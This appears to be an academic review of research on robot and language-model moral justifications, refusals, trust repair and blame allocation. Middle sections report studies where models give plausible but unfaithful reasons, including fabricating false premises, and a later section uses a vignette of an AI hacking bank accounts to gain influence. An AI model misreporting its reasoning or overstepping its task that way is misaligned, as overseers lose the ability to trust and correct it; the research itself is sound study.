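A robot may also have to justify refusing an order. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, has a role that obliges it to, and would not violate a norm by doing it. If an order fails several of these conditions, the robot has to decide which failures to mention.

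A robot may refuse an order both because its arm is too weak and because the order violates a norm. If it mentions only the weak arm, it explains the refusal without justifying it, and people may infer that a stronger robot would have obeyed. If it cites only the norm, people may think it could have carried out the order. Mentioning both takes longer and could make the moral objection seem less serious.

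Hanson, Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment on this choice in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, a paper presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. In their videos, someone orders a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The contents determine how wrong the order is, and the movement determines how hard it is for the robot to carry out. Each of the 97 American participants saw three of the nine combinations. After each one, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred.

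| What the refusal contained | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 |
| The norm and the robot's inability | 126 |
| The robot's inability only | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Participants chose, 89 percent of the time, a refusal that cited the norm. They were almost evenly split on whether the robot should also mention its inability. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the movement had a detectable effect. Some who preferred the norm alone wrote that the robot's throwing ability should not decide whether it throws liquid on someone. Some who wanted both reasons thought knowing the robot's limits would discourage people from giving the order again.

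The preference for citing the norm is clear, but the experiment probably underestimates how useful it is to mention inability. The researchers had already told participants what the robot found difficult, so mentioning it in the refusal gave them little new information. A stranger giving the robot an order might need that information more. Participants rated even the order with the empty cup as fairly wrong (4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7), so the result may not apply to minor breaches of etiquette.

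For now, a sensible default is for the robot to cite the norm first and mention its inability when the listener may not know about it. All the refusals also began with "I cannot do that", which can mean either "I am unable to" or "I must not". A robot could avoid the ambiguity by saying "I will not".

The tone of the reply should also fit the offence. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 participants watched someone ask a robot either for a hint in a board game or to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke. Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request, and liked the robot clearly less afterwards. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too gentle for the wallet request. To choose the right tone, a robot needs both a list of forbidden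 acts and an estimate of how serious the violation is.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Briggs and colleagues point out that a machine that learned its behaviour only from examples has no explicit principles to cite. A language model can cite principles anyway, because it writes text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If it has written that the robot should leave the switch alone and someone asks why, it continues with text that fits the question and its earlier answer, and it can do this without identifying what led to that answer.

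Training may make models more likely to cite norms that don't guide their choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that developers train models to give answers that human or AI raters consider ethical. This rewards language about rights and universal principles whether or not the model acts on them.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible reason, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects what produced the decision. People can also give reasons that are plausible but not faithful. In experiments where researchers secretly swapped the outcome of a choice, participants gave convincing reasons for options they had not chosen. A fluent justification from a person or an AI agent is therefore weak evidence of how the decision was made.

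One possible remedy is to have the model reason before it decides. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Another model classified the stated reasons as consequentialist, such as saving more lives, or deontological, such as treating everyone equally. About 53 percent of the reasons were consequentialist when models reasoned first, compared with about 62 percent when they decided first and explained afterwards.

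The models that decided first talked more about consequences but saved the larger group less often. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.79 for models that reasoned first. These results may be consistent, because a model that saves one doctor instead of two homeless people might cite the doctor's future contribution, which is also a consequentialist reason. But the models' stated reasons also matched their decisions less closely when the reasons came after the decision.

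The reasons a model writes before its answer are not always the real ones either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered this activity to push the model toward a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises to support that answer.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers edited a model's reasoning to include a reason for leaving something out of its answer, then asked the model to explain the omission. In one example, the model left Einstein out of its answer to a question about the twentieth century, though it normally includes him about 99 percent of the time. It fabricated the explanation that most of his work came before that century.

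### Testing whether the stated norm predicts the next choice

These results do not make stated reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. The observers were other language models. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

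gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the explanation removes 0.05 / 0.20 = 25 percent of their errors, and this share is the gain. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly about health and business, each model's explanations gave a gain of 11 to 37 percent. They also helped slightly more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

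Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept the car on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the stated norm would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

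Each model answered each question only once, so some reversals could be due to chance. But when Mayne and colleagues had two of the smaller models answer repeatedly, randomness explained less than half of the shortfall in those models' gains. That check pooled all the datasets, so it does not show how much chance affected the results on the moral dilemmas.

Kasat and colleagues looked for mismatches between justifications and choices within single answers. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, to classify the justifications and choices of 13 models in six moral dilemmas. The two generally corresponded (a correlation-like measure of .61, where 1 is a perfect match), but some models consistently paired high-stage arguments with lower-stage choices. Such a mismatch is weaker evidence than a reversed decision,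 because the same choice can follow from arguments at several stages. A match would also not prove that the argument caused the choice.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports more favourable results for safety decisions. Models decided whether to halt a deployment, and researchers then changed facts such as the cost of halting. When researchers removed that cost, the models mentioned the change in at least 97 percent of their new explanations. When researchers made the harm more severe, the models mentioned it in at least 84 percent. When a model had justified its first decision by expected value, changing the relevant facts reversed the decision as predicted in 59 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. Models may report an explicit change in the facts more reliably than the influence of someone's gender, which they have been trained not to treat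 as a reason.

An auditor can use the same approach on a single justification. Suppose a language model left the mine switch alone and cited the rule against killing an innocent person. The auditor could rerun the case with nobody on the side rail. If the model still leaves the switch alone, that rule can't be the whole reason. The auditor could also change details that the rule makes irrelevant, such as the miner's age or sex, and see whether the decision changes. Each version needs many runs, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

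When the model writes a checklist before deciding, the auditor can edit that too. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test that leaves the case unchanged but alters the model's checklist or rubric to imply a different decision. If the decision stays the same, the model was not relying on the checklist. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can also test whether it had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasons.

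All of these tests measure what the model tends to do. They can expose a false justification, but they can't establish exactly what produced one past decision the way repeating a planner's calculation can. They also require the same version of the model, with the same instructions and inputs. If a company replaces its model after an accident without keeping the old one, the auditor has only the model's stated reason for acting.

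## What a stated justification does to blame, trust and acceptance

A machine's stated reason can affect how people react even if it is not the real one. Suppose the repair robot has thrown the switch, the single miner is dead, and the robot tells the foreman that one should save four lives even if it means sacrificing one. The foreman may blame the robot less, trust it more with the next decision, accept this decision as reasonable, or come to believe that he too should sacrifice one person for four. These outcomes don't always occur together. If he thinks the robot meant well, he may hardly blame it, yet still take it off the switch because he now knows that it is willing to kill a worker. Most experiments measured only some of the four outcomes, and only some had a human and a robot justify the choice in the same words.

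### Why a norm should lower blame when a cause does not

Malle and Phillips put their central finding in the title of their 2023 paper, *A Robot's Justifications, but not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. The title gives the direction of the effects on criticism and trust, but not how large they were, what the robot had done, how it worded its statements, or whether the same justification would have helped a human as much.

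The Path Model, in which people judge an intentional act by the agent's reasons, predicts a contrast of this kind. If the robot tells the foreman that it switched the train because it detected a brake failure, he learns that it knew what was happening and acted on purpose, and neither fact is a reason to blame it less. If he had thought the switch might have moved by accident, the explanation could even make him blame the robot more. By giving a justification, the robot answers his next question, which is whether it had a good enough reason. If he shares the norm the robot cites, he can see the miner's death as a sacrifice for something he also values.

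Philosophers similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An explanation of the act needs only motivating reasons.

However, a justification adds little if the foreman had already guessed the robot's reason or rejects the norm that the justification cites. A causal explanation can also lower blame if it shows that the harm was unintentional. Justifications and explanations should therefore differ most in their effect on blame when the robot clearly acted deliberately and its reason was acceptable but hard to guess.

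Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) reach a similar conclusion about robot design in *Explaining in Time*. They argue that approximate accounts of a system's internal processes are not enough for robots that share spaces with people. A robot that violates expectations should also be able to cite the norms that determined its behaviour and defend them in conversation. Their argument concerns what robots owe people and does not establish how much less people will blame a robot that gives such explanations.

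In *The Role of Accounts and Apologies in Mitigating Blame* (Stowers, 2017), participants judged a human or a machine that had made a harmful moral mistake, with different accounts of why it happened and different apologies. Blame was lowest when a positive account came with a neutral apology. Perhaps a warmer apology undercuts a good reason because apologising seems to concede that the agent acted wrongly. The result suggests that reasons matter, but it doesn't show that citing a norm matters more than giving a cause, because people often account for a mistake with an excuse.

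### Refusing to help, with and without a reason

An experiment on trust comes closer to that contrast. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a 20-minute computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot. They could put out some fires alone but needed the robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot failed to come when needed and stayed away for 30 seconds. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The robot was helping such a person in both versions, but only the second group was told this.

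"I'm busy" only states a cause. Webb and colleagues call the second message an explanation. It also works as a justification for anyone who thinks that rescuing a person comes before putting out a fire, although it doesn't state that norm.

The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 nine times during the game. Just after the refusal, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who had read "I'm busy" and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who had read the reason. By the end, trust had recovered to only 6.21 in the first group but had nearly returned to its earlier level in the second, at 7.89. This final difference between the groups was significant (p = .026).

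The reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who had heard it recovered more of their trust later. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later appraise the reason. It may also matter that players could not check the reason at the time. The robot's account of the evacuation became easier to believe once it came back and worked with them as before.

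The result is less secure than the final ratings suggest. Players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and scores fell by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the other. Only the first fall was statistically significant, and Webb and colleagues count this in favour of giving a reason. But the two falls differ by about half a point, which is little evidence that the messages affected trust differently.

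"I'm busy" is also curt, and it gives no hint that the robot will come later. Players may have responded to the longer message's politeness or its implied promise. A fairer control would be something like "I can't come to help you right now. I need to go to the north stairs first", which is as long and as courteous but cites nothing most people would consider more important than the fire. The experiment also had no human teammate, so it can't show whether a firefighter who gave the same reason would have regained more trust or less.

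A good reason may also lose its effect when used repeatedly. Webb and colleagues cite experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down, and none of its apologies, denials, promises or explanations fully restored their trust.

### Danger from a choice and danger from an error

Most people would respect the firefighting robot's reason. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker one in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* and compared it with an admission of error. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts in a military computer game. They followed a partner who could detect explosives, which was a soldier for half of them and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each of two missions, an explosion went off without warning a few metres ahead of the participant, but did no harm.

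Soon afterwards, the partner explained its advice. In one mission it admitted that the advice had been wrong and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said that it had recommended the quickest route because they had to keep moving and were losing time. Both statements acknowledged that the partner had exposed the participant to danger.

Participants rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles) on scales from 1 to 5. The averages for the soldier and the robot together were:

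| What the partner said, and what participants rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the weak sensor is an excuse, and after hearing it, participants rated the partner's benevolence and integrity almost as highly as before. Their ratings of its ability also partly recovered, even though the partner had just admitted that it couldn't do its job. Kox and colleagues found a possible explanation in the written comments, where some participants separated the partner from its sensor. They did this even when the partner was a robot, although the distinction is more natural for a soldier carrying a device.

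Citing time pressure is closer to a justification. Participants had been ordered to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible, so the partner was appealing to a goal they shared. The appeal didn't help much. Ratings of the partner's ability rose, but integrity ratings hardly changed and benevolence ratings fell by another half point. Participants also liked the partner less after this reason than after the excuse.

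Under the Path Model, the excuse makes the event an accident, whereas citing time pressure confirms that the partner took the risk knowingly. People's response then depends on whether the reason was good enough, and saving a few minutes is a poor reason to someone who nearly walked into an explosive. The firefighting robot also made a choice at the player's expense, but it did so to get someone out of a burning building. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can forgive a deliberate trade-off if enough was at stake. But the experiments differ in other ways. The firefighting robot withheld help and did not lead anyone into danger, and its players had several more rounds of cooperation in which to recover. Kox and colleagues took their last measurement soon after the partner gave its reason, before participants knew whether its next advice was sound.

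Every participant heard one of the two reasons, so some of the recovery may have come from the shock wearing off rather than from the reasons. This doesn't affect the difference between the two statements, which fits a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen that Webb and colleagues cite. In that experiment, a robot that had strayed from its instructions regained the most trust when it pointed to external factors and the least when it admitted to a failure of integrity.

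A company that cares only about trust would therefore do better to have its robot blame a weak sensor than admit that it weighed someone's safety against the schedule. If the robot did make that trade-off, the excuse would be a lie, and the restored trust would be misplaced. Kox and colleagues make the related point that a fall in trust can be useful when it teaches people their partner's priorities.

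### The same reason from a person and from a robot

Kox and colleagues had the soldier and the robot say exactly the same words, and participants forgave neither more readily than the other, whether for an error or for a choice. After the excuse, the benevolence rating rose from 3.1 to 3.8 for the soldier and from 3.2 to 3.8 for the robot. After the appeal to time pressure, it fell to 2.7 for both. The researchers had expected participants to forgive the soldier more readily for an error and the robot more readily for a choice, because earlier studies had found that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

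The robot's reason affected how participants judged it even though the explosion was the same in both missions, which is fairly good evidence that people take a robot's reasons into account. The evidence that people treat robots and humans alike is weaker, because with 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both partners were also game characters controlled by an experimenter in the next room, and participants rated the soldier as only slightly more humanlike than the robot (2.7 against 2.2 out of 5).

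Time pressure and weak sensors are equally believable reasons from a soldier and a robot, but some other reasons are not. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 292 Americans were given a story about a stranger who offers them a cookie, saying that some were left over from having food with friends. The stranger was either a person or a small humanoid robot, and in half of the stories also offered the participant $2 to eat the cookie. Participants rated how plausible it was that such an agent had just eaten cookies with friends, giving the person 5.45 out of 7 and the robot 2.75.

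The less plausible participants found the statement, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the agent and the less often they accepted the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues also report that plausibility mattered more for the robot than for the person, but for acceptance this difference was no longer significant when they put nine excluded outliers back into the analysis.

The experiment by Lebrun and colleagues can't establish whether an implausible reason leaves a robot worse off than saying nothing, because every agent gave the same reason and none stayed silent. It also didn't vary plausibility directly. Participants decided about the cookie and rated the agent's intentions before they rated the plausibility of its statement, so those who already distrusted the robot may have judged its statement more harshly. The results also may not carry over to decisions about a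 miner's death, which is far more serious than an unwanted cookie.

Even so, the problem is likely to arise in moral cases. A repairman who left the switch alone could say, "I couldn't bring myself to kill him," and many people would sympathise. The same sentence from a robot would probably sound false or manipulative. If people blame the repairman less because they understand his reluctance, the robot can't reduce its blame by claiming to feel reluctant too. It could more credibly say that it follows a rule against killing. An experimenter could test this by having both agents give both reasons, then asking participants how plausible each reason is and how much blame each agent deserves.

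Apologies may have a similar problem. Stowers found that the kind of apology greatly affected how trustworthy the human seemed, but ratings of the machine varied much less. Participants were also less sure that the machine had been in control of its behaviour. They may have doubted that it had anything to apologise for, though this explanation goes beyond the data.

Starr and colleagues asked how a robot should advise a human coworker in a dilemma. Participants judged both robot and human advisers more positively when the advisers put the common good ahead of one person's life. People therefore seem to prefer the same advice from both in such a dilemma, which makes the designers' problem somewhat easier. But the finding concerns what the adviser recommended, and leaves open how much a stated reason would add.

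### Accepting a decision and relying on the machine

People may approve of an adviser without following its advice, or trust a partner without wanting to work with it again. Kox and colleagues asked participants whether they would take the same partner on another mission. For the robot, the average answer was 3.2 out of 5 after the excuse and 2.5 after the appeal to time pressure. For the soldier, the averages were 2.8 and 2.5. None of these differences was significant, despite the clear effect on benevolence and integrity. Kox and colleagues measured willingness with a single question to 44 people, so they could have missed an effect of the reasons.

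In one study, people put moral questions to Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, either through a humanlike robot or on a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but were hesitant about relying on such systems in the future. Neither version justified its answers, a shortcoming that means comparing them can't show whether reasons would have made people readier to rely on the system. Some people may not want moral advice from a machine even if it gives good reasons.

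How much people want reasons may also depend on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* reports that, in severe dilemmas, participants attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that seemed competent, particularly when it recommended accepting a harm to prevent a worse one. One of the researchers suggested that people expect clear explanations and a sense of accountability in such cases. This is an interpretation of how people responded to the chatbot's manner, and testing it directly would require varying whether the chatbot gave reasons.

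In *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 people videos of a worker who waits until a colleague has left the room and then asks a robot for something improper, from a playful prank to tampering with pay codes. Participants found the robot's refusals more appropriate when they were direct than when they relied on hints or friendly appeals to team spirit. Some described the indirect style as uncanny or irritating.

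One of the two direct styles was formal and deferred to rules, while the other was simply blunt. People can therefore find a refusal that cites a rule appropriate, but the advantage of directness doesn't show that the rule itself persuaded anyone. Mott and colleagues also asked observers, and the worker who wanted the pay codes might have judged the refusal less favorably.

### Taking over the machine's moral view

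A justification could also change what listeners themselves think is right. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, looked for this effect with a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often went along with a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. They divided 165 participants in Russia into four groups, and every group answered 18 trolley-style dilemmas. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. A second group joined a video call with six people who worked for the experimenters and gave identical answers.

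The other two groups heard a synthetic voice they took to be an autonomous AI, though a hidden experimenter was playing recordings. The AI only announced its choice to one group, while for the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against commonly accepted norms.

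Venerina and colleagues measured how far each participant's answers lay from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The two AI groups differed significantly (p = .001), but the AI with reasons and the human majority did not (p = .60). By this measure, an AI that gives reasons sways people considerably more than one that doesn't.

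Venerina and colleagues' description of their measure leaves the direction of their main result in doubt. They write that the predicted answers came from the control group. Taken literally, a small distance would then mean that participants answered like people under no influence, and the AI with reasons would have swayed them less. Their own reading, that it swayed them more, is still more likely. The human majority produced the smallest distance, and unanimous majorities are known to produce conformity. In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's choices tended to dismiss it as badly trained, while some who had heard its reasons described them as a guide. But readers should not have to infer the direction of the main result from this indirect evidence.

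It is also unclear which moral view participants would have adopted from the AI. Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as deontological, yet conclude that the AI's reasoning moved people toward utilitarian choices. The sentence about preserving more lives is also utilitarian. The experiment may show that giving reasons makes an AI more persuasive, but it can't show that people adopt a particular moral theory from the AI.

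Participants gave each answer aloud and then entered it on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that didn't. Venerina and colleagues infer that the human group changed only what people said in public, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. But spoken and written answers would also match if the AI had not influenced people, and they matched most closely in the group where the AI had less effect. Since participants filled in the form moments after speaking, the experiment also doesn't show whether any change lasted.

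It also does not compare a human and an AI giving the same justification. The AI had the advantage of giving reasons, while the six people on the call gave only answers but outnumbered it. With about 40 people in each group, the true difference between the humans and the AI could plausibly be as large as the gap between the two versions of the AI. One person who gave the AI's reasons word for word would make a better comparison.

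Changing one's mind after hearing an argument need not be a fault, but people may defer to anything that sounds like moral reasoning. In one of the recorded messages, the AI cited the principle of double effect and said that permissibility depends on intent rather than outcome. That claim alone doesn't settle which option is right. If participants followed such messages as readily as relevant arguments, they were probably responding to the AI's apparent expertise, and they might not have noticed. Venerina and colleagues cite experiments by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its influence on them.

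Adoption also makes it harder to interpret a fall in blame. The foreman may blame the robot less because he sees that it meant well, even though he still thinks it should have left the switch alone. Or the robot may have convinced him that throwing the switch was right. His blame rating could be the same in both cases. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by asking him, before and after the robot's justification, whether a human repairman should throw the switch in the same situation. If the robot has convinced him, his answer about the repairman should change.

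## How blame is divided among machine, user, developer and victim

When an AI agent causes harm, someone has usually given it an instruction, a company has built it, and the victim may have been careless. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to judge several parties at once. In their story, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to do so by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily or no one.

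The main experiment had just over 50 participants per version. When Henry asked the AI for money, the AI received 73.7 points and Henry 49.7. When he explicitly ordered it to break into the accounts, the AI received 47.4 and Henry 86.7. In a third version, Henry only told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, and hacked the bank without being asked. The ratings were almost the same as in the first version, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Henry.

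Participants apparently cared much more about who chose the crime than about who chose the goal behind it. It is odd that Henry received 49 points just for talking about his plans, but ratings of him varied widely (a standard deviation of 35). The AI's 47 points for obeying an order are also notable, because people who saw it as a mere tool should have given it close to zero.

### The same role for a human and an AI

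Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for 160 new participants. Now the AI gave Henry the instruction, and Henry hacked the bank. Together with the original versions, this gives a blame rating for a human and an AI in each of four roles:

| Role in the hacking | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank, and did it | 94 | 74 |

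The human received more blame than the AI in every role, and the gap was largest, at 40 points, for carrying out an order. Following orders seems to partly excuse the AI but hardly excuse Henry at all. In the drone surveys, the chain of command did seem to reduce the human pilot's blame, but a pilot's superiors have authority over the pilot. An AI has no authority over Henry, so he could have ignored it. Participants may have assumed that the AI had less freedom to refuse.

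The participants who read the swapped versions joined later and were about seven years older on average, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison. The swapped stories are also strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign. Neither problem seems big enough to explain gaps of 20 to 40 points.

### Adding a developer

The next experiment added the AI's developer to the story. Henry again asked only for money, but he then left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, and the developer had not properly tested the AI's security. The developer received 82.2 points of blame, the AI 68.5 and Henry 36.4. Henry's fall from 49.7 was statistically significant (p = .044), but the AI's fall from 73.7 was not. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces the user's blame but not the AI's.

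The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Henry's blame fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, but a direct test found no significant difference between these changes. The earlier story also mentioned Henry's political campaign, which the developer version left out. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment included neither the campaign nor the developer, and its 50 participants gave Henry 45.0 points. His blame in the developer version was less than 9 points below that, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. But the shopping trip made Henry look more careless, which may have hidden a larger fall.

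When Henry ordered the hacking, adding the developer to the story left the blame on him and the AI about the same. In this version, the company knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. The company received 77.8 points of blame, Henry 87.5 and the AI 49.2. Mentioning the developer mainly gave people one more party to blame, whereas mentioning the engineers in Chen and Xie's mine-train study changed what people would permit the robot to do.

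Changing how the story described the AI had a clearer effect on Henry's rating. Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, the model received 69.9 points, the tool 79.3 and Henry 28.2. His rating was 22 points lower than in the main experiment and 17 lower than in the first, though his actions were the same. A user in court might therefore benefit if their lawyer described the AI as a collection of parts. The description made no significant difference when Henry had ordered the crime.

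### Mock jurors and a defendant who cannot pay

Someone who wants compensation can't collect it from an AI system, because under American law the system is not a legal person. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where the blame goes when jurors learn this. Their 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each judged two of four civil cases alone and online, with no other jurors to argue with. In each case someone had lost $100,000:

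- A scammer used a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-generated diet, and added the fasting that the friend recommended.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers.
- An AI system asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted the records of a shop that shared the server.

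Participants first learned that a party is legally at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

In the first phase, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that developed and deployed it. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases they judged, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in about 40 percent of verdicts on the novel and 37 percent on the deleted records, but in only 16 percent on the fake kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet, two cases where it had not clearly contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the records and gave the company no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the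 deletion".

Participants had also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each human or corporate party caused the harm, intended it, and should and could have prevented it. These judgments are steps in the Path Model, and they predicted fairly well who would get more fault, but were much worse at predicting equal shares. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, the one judged to have more of the duty and capacity to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent by chance. Parties given identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time, against 27 percent by chance.

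In the second phase, participants learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided 100 percent among the other three parties. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the results with three people who had given identical answers about the leaked novel:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three people | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, person A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
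| Second phase, person B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, person C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Person A gave the AI's whole share to the company. As another participant put it, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Person B seems to have multiplied every share by 100/85. Person C more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the company's, though the facts of the case had not changed.

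### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 percent

Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of blame from the AI to the user or victim "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share, so any increase for the victim or user is leakage:

absolute leakage = share in second phase − share in first phase

The proportional measure assumes only that the three remaining parties should keep their relative shares. If the AI originally had a percent of the fault, then:

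proportional leakage = share in second phase − 100 × share in first phase / (100 − a)

In person B's verdict, the absolute leakage to the victim is 12 − 10 = 2 points, but the proportional leakage is only 12 − 11.8 = 0.2 points. In person C's verdict, the figures are 15 and 13.2 points. Person B's verdict therefore counts as leakage only on the absolute measure, and person C's on both. To allow for rounding, the researchers ignored changes of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger.

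On the absolute measure, blame leaked to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73 percent). It went to the user alone in 31 verdicts, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. For the proportional measure, the researchers dropped two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, because these left nothing to rescale. Blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95 (27 percent).

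The higher figure measures how often participants departed from the principle that a company should answer for everything its AI does. Many people would reject that principle, so 27 percent is the safer description of how often participants changed their view of the other parties. Even so, the 27 percent could include people who would have changed their minds anyway, because no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still in the case. It also isn't a net figure, because verdicts that favoured the victim and user, such as person A's, do not offset the others.

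But the proportional measure can also miss leakage. The participant who gave the AI 65 percent of the fault gave the company none, so the company's rescaled share is also zero. If this participant would have blamed the company in a story that didn't treat the AI as a separate party, the company had already escaped blame before the second phase began.

### What one percentage point can cost

Suppose a juror in a $100,000 case assigns 50 percent of the fault to the deployer, 35 percent to the user, 15 percent to the AI and none to the victim. If the deployer takes over the AI's share, the deployer bears 65 percent and the user 35 percent, and the victim can recover the full $100,000.

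Suppose one of those 15 points goes to the victim instead. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the victim's share from the $100,000 compensation, leaving $99,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

Under contributory negligence, leakage stops a victim from recovering damages only if the juror would otherwise have assigned that victim no fault. The victim in the leaked-novel table already had 10 percent of the fault, and would have recovered nothing under this rule even if the AI's whole share had gone to the company. Rescaling cannot bar a faultless victim from recovering, because a share of zero stays at zero. The risk comes from jurors like person C, who add to the victim's share in particular. Only 13 of the 95 verdicts did this on the proportional measure, and some of the victims in those verdicts may already have had some fault.

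Blame that shifts to the user can also cost the victim money. If all 15 points go to the user, the deployer and user have 50 percent each. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if the user is bankrupt, the victim gets $50,000 instead of $65,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can still collect the full $100,000 from either defendant at fault.

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two thirds of the participants a rule with such a cliff, and an on-screen calculator converted their percentages into dollars as they typed. Few participants used this information to help a victim. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, and one of those crossed to the victim's disadvantage. Of the 131 verdicts from people who had learned only rules without a cliff, 3 crossed it. Across all the rules, the instruction raised the share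 of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (p = .036).

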